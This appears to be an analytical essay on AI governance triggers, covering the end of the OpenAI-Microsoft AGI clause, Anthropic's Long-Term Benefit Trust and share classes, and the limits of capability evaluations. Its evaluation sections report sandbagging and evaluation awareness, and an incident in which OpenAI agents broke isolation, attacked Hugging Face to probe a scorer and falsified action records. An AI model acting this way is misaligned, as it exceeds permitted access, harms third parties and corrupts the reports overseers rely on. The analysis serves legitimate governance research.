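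The announcement doesn't use the term AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer had any effect, as did The Verge and Directions on Microsoft (2026). They must be right about the payments, since payments that continue regardless of progress can't stop at AGI. The exclusivity no longer existed, and the main licence already had a fixed end date. Only Microsoft's access to research methods remains unresolved. The April announcement doesn't cover it, so a panel might in principle still have something to decide before 2030.

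The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and cited flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability", but they did not explain what had been unpredictable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them.

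OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want that exchange. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the partnership limited its reach among business customers, Index.vn reports. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft. These reasons explain why exclusivity ended, but they don't directly explain why the payments stopped depending on AGI, which we can only infer.

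One possible reason is that the clause discouraged investment. According to a Particle.news summary, OpenAI sought to renegotiate because it feared the clause would deter Microsoft from investing more, though the summary is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Another possible reason is that both chief executives had lost faith in the concept of AGI. Altman had called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had been dismissive of companies declaring that they had reached it, as The Decoder noted when the two nevertheless signed a contract that relied on it. OpenAI's plans to go public may also have mattered, because new shareholders would want to know how long the payments would last. The Verge wrote that spring that OpenAI was reportedly racing to go public. The company had ruled out a 2026 listing by September over AI safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's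 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), but that doesn't show what its negotiators expected in April.

The most convincing explanation, also an inference, is that a date and a cap worked better than the AGI trigger. Microsoft gave up the chance to collect payments without limit if AGI never came, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early. In return, neither had to prove to a court or panel what counts as AGI. Theorists expect this kind of renegotiation when both parties can gain from replacing a bad trigger.

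The companies could make this substitution because they cared about money, which they could count directly. Someone worried about a dangerous model can't replace the capability threshold with a date, since the danger may come before that date. The people OpenAI meant to benefit by keeping AGI out of commercial hands had no part in the talks, except through OpenAI's nonprofit.

### The promise to help a safer rival

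OpenAI's charter contains a second clause that depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The clause addresses the fear of a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

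The stakes here are much larger than in the Microsoft contract, because OpenAI would stop competing and might use its staff and computing power to help a rival. Yet the trigger is weaker in almost every respect. It is a forecast, and even hindsight can't settle whether the chance of success was above one half, because a project with a 60% chance can fail and one with a 30% chance can succeed. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. Its leaders' private benefits would be at stake in all three judgments.

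Microsoft had a signed contract and the money to defend it. OpenAI's charter promises to help a rival, but it doesn't give the rival a right to demand that help or name anyone outside OpenAI who could enforce the promise. OpenAI still treated the promise as part of its governance. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists it next to the cap on investors' returns, as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

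The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but, according to Index.vn, the company's newer principles leave out the idea of stepping aside for a rival. Altman (2026) set out these principles in *Our principles* on April 26, the day before the amended Microsoft agreement. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under this kind of approach, developers would slow down together without any of them having to concede the lead.

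OpenAI has therefore left the old promise in its charter while basing its policy on something else. It needed Microsoft's signature to end the AGI clause, but it can let the charter promise lapse without anyone else's consent because the charter has no second party.

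## Anthropic's charter: control that moves with money, time and founders

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built one of its safety commitments into its shares, so that commitment is harder to drop than OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. These shares earn no money, but they let the trustees elect and remove first one, then two, and eventually a majority of Anthropic's directors.

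When it introduced the Trust, Anthropic explained that ordinary company law makes directors accountable to shareholders, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have none of these powers.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may give up some profit for the public good. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes law professor Stavros Gadinis, who explains the point with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he would run it badly. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. But they have little reason to refuse if shareholders alone decide whether they keep their seats, and Anthropic's Trust is intended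 to give them one.

### How the Trust got its majority

The original plan assumed a board of five, with the Trust eventually electing three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its charter), the Trust would gain the right to elect the third director on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

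The funding trigger would bring the transfer forward if the company grew quickly. However, the board had to declare that the condition had occurred, and the transfer would change who controlled the board. A borrower that calculates its own debt ratio is in a similar position. The board could delay the Trust's majority by putting off its declaration, but only until the fixed date in May 2027.

In practice, the Trust got its majority well after it probably had the right to one, and soon lost it:

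| Date | Event | The Trust's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Early investment documents provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" | No directors due until 2023 |
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates the Class T shares | A right to one director, later two |
| Probably by July 2025 | The final step takes effect | A right to a majority |
| April 14, 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | 4 of 7 directors |
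| May 2026 | Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigns | 3 of 6 directors, with one seat empty |

The July 2025 date is an inference. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the eight months had started by then if the board declared the $6 billion milestone promptly. The Trust did not appoint enough directors for a majority until April 2026, and that majority lasted about a month.

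*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), went through the board seat by seat in October, when Kreps's seat was still empty. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had an extra vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the three directors the Trust had not chosen could win most disputes by voting together. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat, so leaving it empty worked like a partial waiver, whether or not they intended one.

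An earlier version of the certificate had weakened the Trust's majority in another way. Some matters, listed in a private agreement with investors, could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The Trust's directors would have fallen just short on their own, since three directors out of five make 60% and four out of seven make 57%. As loops notes, the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 does not contain this rule, although the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

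### What the triggers measure

Anthropic said it was handing over the board in steps because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and expected its effects on society to grow as the company matured. Money raised is a rough measure of that growth, and it is much easier to check than the danger of a model.

Money can also be a very poor measure of danger. If a cheap breakthrough had let Anthropic build a dangerous model after raising only $5 billion, the Trust might have had to wait until 2027 for its majority. If the company had instead spent $6 billion on models that barely improved, the Trust would have gained its majority anyway.

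The funding trigger moves control when the company does well, as in Hart's example of the start-up that outgrows its founder. The founders were unlikely to turn down funding to keep control of a few board seats, since Anthropic needed billions of dollars for computing power. The phase-in also differs from a loan covenant because nothing moves control back. Once the final step has taken effect, the Trust's right to choose most directors is closer to permanent delegation than to a contingent right.

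### What the share offering changed

Before 2026, Anthropic's founders had no guaranteed majority of shareholder votes. In September 2026, the company asked its shareholders to approve one, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, followed on October 26 and sets out five classes of shares.

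| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| F | The founders' holding company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
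| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, kept the same structure, except that the company would now authorise the Class E shares just before the offering closed rather than on completion. The regulator cleared the offering the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed on November 20.

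The founders' single Class F share gives them 50.1% of the vote. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither that nor any number of new shares issued by the company would reduce their voting power.

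The founders can still lose this control if they disagree or leave. When most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. If Class A holders support a proposal by 70% to 30%, the founders' 50.1% divides the same way, so the public in effect decides the outcome. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

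That last rule is a contingent control right in the strict sense. If five founders left for good, ordinary shareholders would gain the deciding vote on general matters and on the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, as described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trigger is easy to verify because anyone can count founders, but it doesn't depend on whether Claude is harmless or extremely dangerous.

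The new structure also limits the Trust's majority. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, but the board's nominating committee can reject its choice for one of the four, the "designated" director, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee does so, employees vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which most listed companies would have to fill with independent directors.

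So the Trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval, the founders can fill three, and the designated director has the deciding vote, as an outsider does on some start-up boards. The Trust proposes this director, but the committee or the employees must agree.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic considered the Trust an experiment and doubted it would get everything right the first time, so it added "failsafe" provisions. These let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

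As of late 2025, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives two ways to reach the supermajority. The first requires shareholders with 85% of the votes, excluding the Trust's own shares. The second requires agreement from three groups: holders of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the shares from the company's first main funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Before November 2025, the first method may have required only 75% of the votes, but the source for this is a machine-generated entry on Longterm Wiki.

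Any group with more than 15% of the votes could block the first method, and founders holding just over a quarter of the founders' shares could block the second. Changing the certificate to weaken the Trust also required approval from 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three chosen by the Trust.

Outsiders nevertheless disagreed about what the documents allowed. loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper in which legal scholars wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. The magazine called this power a "kill switch". The scholars still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

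The offering changed who can overrule the Trust. From a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can do so together. The founders therefore need the employees' support, but they no longer need outside investors' support as they did under the three-group test.

This makes the Trust safer if the danger is that investors will demand profits at the public's expense, because it takes the decision away from them. It makes the Trust less safe if the danger is that the company's leaders will rush out a model to be first, since two of the founders are the chief executive and the president. In that case, the employees become the main protection. They may care more about safety than a typical investor does, but they also tend to own shares and to trust the people they work for.

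Sam Altman's return to OpenAI shows why this alliance matters. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back four days after his dismissal in 2023. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. OpenAI's employees won without a formal vote, but Anthropic's employees would have one if they sided with its founders against the Trust.

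Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to another holder or ceases to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if the new holder didn't support the company's public benefit purpose, directors would still have to follow the provisions on that purpose. Those provisions give directors wide discretion, so they are a much weaker constraint than a trustee who can remove directors.

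### Notice before a model changes hands

One rule in the certificate seems to depend on what a model can do. loops reports that Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. The company's own description of the Class T shares is broadly consistent with this. It mentions "protective provisions" that entitle the Trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but it doesn't mention models. The report by loops also concerns the certificate in force before the offering, so it is weaker evidence about the current rules.

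Even if the rule has survived, it informs the trustees but doesn't transfer the decision to them. A bank with the same right would learn that its borrower was about to sell a factory but could not refuse permission. To stop a transfer, the trustees would have to persuade the board, or replace enough directors to change its decision, before the transfer went through. An earlier version of the certificate gave them five calendar days for a sale of shares carrying at least half the votes. That would be little time to find new directors, let alone to get the nominating committee or the employees to approve the designated director.

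A transfer is also different from a release. When Anthropic releases a new Claude model, customers use it over the internet while the model stays on computers that Anthropic owns or rents. A rule about transferring a model to another organisation therefore wouldn't obviously cover an ordinary release, which is the usual way for a dangerous capability to reach the public.

### How strong the Trust is

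The first detailed criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The complaint still applied on October 22, 2026, when *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a powerful trust with undisclosed rules.

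Anthropic answered much of this criticism four days later by filing the trust agreement with its prospectus. The share structure addresses another part. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in the company, but their shares carry no votes, so they can't outvote the trustees.

The published agreement gave critics new material, however. In the Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on AI standards, explains that outside investors can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Investors can band together to reach 10%, but in a company with an expected value of about $1.5 trillion, that would still take an enormous amount of money. The trustees with votes, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The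 members of the public whom the Trust exists to protect have no such rights unless they are also very large shareholders.

Another objection concerns the trustees. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Both had left by April 2024, and the Trust was slow to replace them. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth place was empty. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

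That seems fair, and it matters because whoever receives control of a decision has to understand it. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of making decisions in a crisis, and Stubbs sits on a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. But neither is known for work on whether a model might deceive its developers. They could take expert advice, but they would then depend on somebody to warn them in time, most obviously Anthropic's own staff.

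Anthropic has answered critics partly by saying that it intended the Trust to choose directors who will take extreme risks seriously, not to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Such directors could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have a reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to be first. On this view, a trustee needs good judgment about people more than technical knowledge. The argument is reasonable for a slow problem, such as a chief executive who neglects safety for a year, but less convincing when a launch is a week away.

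Anthropic has sometimes described the Trust more ambitiously. When Bernanke joined in June 2026, Anthropic said that the Trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Four months later, its prospectus stated that neither the Trust nor its trustees had authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The two descriptions are compatible only if the check works through the choice of directors and the trustees' advice. Bilanz overstates the Trust's power under the charter when it suggests that the Trust can itself block important decisions. Outside the charter, Anthropic's safety policy does require the Trust's approval in one narrow case.

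The public record shows the Trust appointing directors and filling its own vacancies, but not delaying, restricting or stopping the release of a model. The Trust may still have influence that the record doesn't show. Companies near a covenant threshold cut their debt before any lender has to act, and a chief executive who knows that the trustees choose most of the board may similarly drop a risky plan without anyone hearing of it. But for much of 2026 the trustees left one of their board seats empty, which gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote if the board split evenly, so he had less reason to worry about their views than the charter suggests.

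## Can capability evaluations serve as triggers?

Anthropic's trustees can change the board, but they first need to be told that a model has become dangerous. A bank gets its warning from a ratio in the borrower's accounts. A capability evaluation produces a number that looks similar, which is how many of a set of tasks the model completes. The threshold might be completing half of a set of hacking tasks that would each take an expert a day.

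For an evaluation score to trigger a transfer of control, people have to agree on what it measures, and a second test has to give about the same result. The evaluator should have no stake in the result, and neither the developer nor the model should be able to manipulate it easily. The score also has to arrive before the decision it is supposed to affect.

### Luck

Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the model passes or fails each one independently. A model with a true success rate of 45% should stay below a threshold of 50%, but it will complete 50 or more tasks about 18% of the time through luck. The typical size of the error is:

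Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the threshold is one standard error from p. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the chance of a false trigger falls below 0.1%.

Real tasks often resemble each other, which makes a test less informative than it looks. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, a model that solves one task in a group will solve all five. The evaluator then has only 20 independent results, and the chance of a false trigger rises to about 41%.

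A developer could also avoid the trigger by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest score. If the threshold is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 55% should set off the trigger, but it would score below 50% on about 13% of 100-task tests. With five such tests, each using fresh tasks, the developer would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. A contract would need to fix in advance the number of tests and how to combine their results.

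### Getting a model's best performance

More tasks don't help if the evaluator gets less out of the model than a determined user would. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better instructions, more time or useful software tools. Suppose a model could complete 55% of the tasks, but weak instructions and missing tools lower its score to 45%. A 100-task test will miss that the model has crossed the threshold 82% of the time, and a 1,000-task test will miss it almost always.

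The next table compares a dangerous AI model that can complete 55% of the tasks with a safe one that can complete 45%. Weak elicitation lowers both scores by 10 points. The last column gives q, the accuracy of the signal in Aghion and Bolton's model, assuming dangerous and safe AI models are equally common.

| Test | Safe model sets off the trigger | Dangerous model doesn't | Accuracy q |
|---|---|---|---|
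| 100 tasks, full elicitation | 18% | 13% | 84% |
| 1,000 tasks, full elicitation | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 100 tasks, weak elicitation | 0.1% | 82% | 59% |
| 1,000 tasks, weak elicitation | almost never | over 99.9% | 50% |

When elicitation is weak, the larger test is worse because it passes every model, dangerous or not, while the smaller test catches some dangerous models by luck. Lowering the threshold to 40% would fix this if the evaluator knew that the shortfall was 10 points, but an evaluator who knew that could probably have avoided the shortfall.

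In Aghion and Bolton's model, renegotiation corrects the outcome when a trigger fails to fire as it should. It can't be relied on for AI capability triggers, because the people at risk have no part in the renegotiation.

Faulty tasks lower a model's score, as weak elicitation does. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible by mistake, a model that can do 55% of the others will score 49.5%, just under the threshold.

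### Models that recognise or manipulate the test

Unlike a company's debt ratio, an AI model may notice that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of its models up to July, lists it among the limitations of the company's safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than it believes.

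A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose. If a model that can do 55% of the tasks recognised a fifth of them as tests and deliberately failed those, it would score 44%. Evaluators look for this partly by reading the model's written reasoning. *Progress Report* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes how METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many instances of the model cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

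An incident in July 2026 shows how far models may go to influence a score. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software in a specified way and retrieve a "flag" as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

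The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

These agents tried to appear more capable than they were, which would cause a false trigger. A model with a reason to look weak could use the same skills to cause a missed trigger. The sampling calculation also assumes independent results, and 1,200 agents that share their work don't produce 1,200 independent results. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Evaluators rely on such records to detect whether a model is cheating or deliberately underperforming.

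### Tests that are too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models complete almost everything in it. Its scores can no longer be used to distinguish a model that has just reached a dangerous level from one far beyond it. If the threshold lies above the test's hardest tasks, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can do AI research have already saturated, as ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report itself, Anthropic still judged that its models were below its threshold for automated research, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR's survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

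Developers can write harder tasks, but a task that takes a skilled person a month is expensive to write and to check. Measuring how well people do on it also takes a long time, and the next model may arrive before the results do.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on the overall pace of progress, which can keep rising after individual tests have saturated. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety rules, a developer can cross this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four parts:

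- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power.
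- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In the policy's numerical example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and learn to use it 3 times as efficiently, which gives them 9 times as much "effective" computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only 3 times, efficiency has to grow 27 times, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

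Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If ideas and experiments matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast takes about nine times as much research labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. An evaluator who asked staff how much faster they work could therefore get a very large number even though overall progress had barely doubled.

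The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Suppose capabilities rose by 10 points in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Progress in 2026 was 2.5 times as fast as in 2024 but only 1.7 times as fast as in 2025. If AI made no significant contribution to research in 2025, that year belongs in the baseline and Anthropic is below the threshold. If AI was already helping a lot, 2025 doesn't count and Anthropic is above it. (These figures are invented, and the real baseline would have to cover three model generations.)

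The cause of a change is also hard to establish. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and other leading developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year throughout and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total sped up mostly because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. An index that combines several developers' models could mislead in the same way.

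### How Anthropic and METR applied it

In 2026 Anthropic went from a confident no to a qualified yes in nine months:

| Date | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | The risk from automated research is very low |
| August 14 | Anthropic, in public | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | Probably just under 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
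| November 2 | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't met it |
| November 10 | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build |

Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two judgments from November 9 and 10 are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic made the second in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic may have disclosed it partly because a company selling shares risks lawsuits if it leaves out something investors ought to know.

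The February judgment rested partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found it inadequate as evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research on its own in key fields.

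METR could read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A single figure can't show bunching, but this one was just below the threshold, and Anthropic, which had a stake in the result, chose how to describe it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

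METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to make its own estimate. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

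Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, concludes from this evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate of about two and puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3. A bank and its borrower can argue about what counts as earnings, but once they agree, they can calculate whether the ratio is 3.97 or 4.03. Honest experts with the same data on Anthropic can't tell whether its figure is above or below 2.

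That makes the threshold a poor trigger for a contract, although it may be a good description of what to worry about. Anthropic seems aware of this. It says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

### Measurers and their stakes

METR has no financial interest in the result, but it needs the developer's permission to see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. The public therefore has a competent outsider's judgment but can't check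 how METR reached it.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing from it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents shows a subtler pressure on evaluators. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and three investigators had six days on its premises to understand more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also admitted that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgment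 calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator whose results could take a product away from the developer would face much more of this pressure. For an evaluation to serve as a trigger, the evaluator would need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

### Readings that come too late

METR's judgment about the July 15 models appeared on November 5, nearly four months later. If the pace of progress has doubled, developers had by then made as much progress as they used to make in about eight months. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so it resembles a loan covenant that the bank tests quarterly or half-yearly, though some more capable models need an analysis between reports.

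Part of the delay comes from the measurements. A benchmark measures a finished model's capability, so it reveals faster research only after that research has produced a model. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The words "or expect" in the definition address this problem by letting Anthropic declare the threshold met before any model shows it, as it did in November. But a forecast is even harder to verify than a measurement. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, observed that Anthropic had not specified the evidence behind its earlier warning. An expected crossing is useful when the company wants to act early, but if it doesn't, nobody outside can prove what it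 expected.

### Other triggers

Contracts or laws could use something other than a capability score to move control.

| Trigger | What an outsider can verify | When the reading arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The score, with access to the model | Before release, if the test is ready | Weak elicitation can hide the danger |
| Training compute | The amount, from computing records | Before or during training | Better methods need less of it |
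| Expert panel | The vote | After the panel has studied the evidence | Members can share the same blind spot |
| Incident | The event, if somebody notices it | After something has gone wrong | Too late for irreversible harm |
| No accepted proof of safety by a date | The date and the judge's decision | On a known day | Can stop a safe model with a weak safety case |

**Training compute** is the number of calculations used to train a model. A model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming on tests, and the developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is an input, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 90 units of compute today will take 30 next year and 10 the year after, so a fixed threshold of 90 would soon miss it. METR is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's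 acceleration, according to Lorica, so a trigger based on that growth would have missed it too. Compute is better suited to deciding which models need expensive tests than to deciding who controls them.

**An expert panel** can weigh evidence that no single test captures, such as signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. It also solves part of the verification problem, because a court can easily verify that four of five experts voted yes, even if it can't determine how fast AI research is progressing. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to use their AGI panel this way. If each of five members is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 84% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading evidence from the developer, they will all be wrong, and adding members helps as little as adding near-copies of a task to an evaluation.

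**Incidents** show what models do outside a test, which avoids most of the problems of elicitation and test awareness. They also persuade people who distrust forecasts. But somebody has to notice them, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was under way. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it was more confident that the risk was very low because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That reasoning works for common problems, but a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each day would not happen in 99.7% of months.

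A trigger based on **failure to prove safety by a date** reverses the burden of proof. The developer keeps control only if it convinces a judge by the deadline that the model is safe, so a saturated test or a missing answer counts against the developer. Anthropic's first policy came fairly close to this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive argued that a commitment by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead, Semafor reported.

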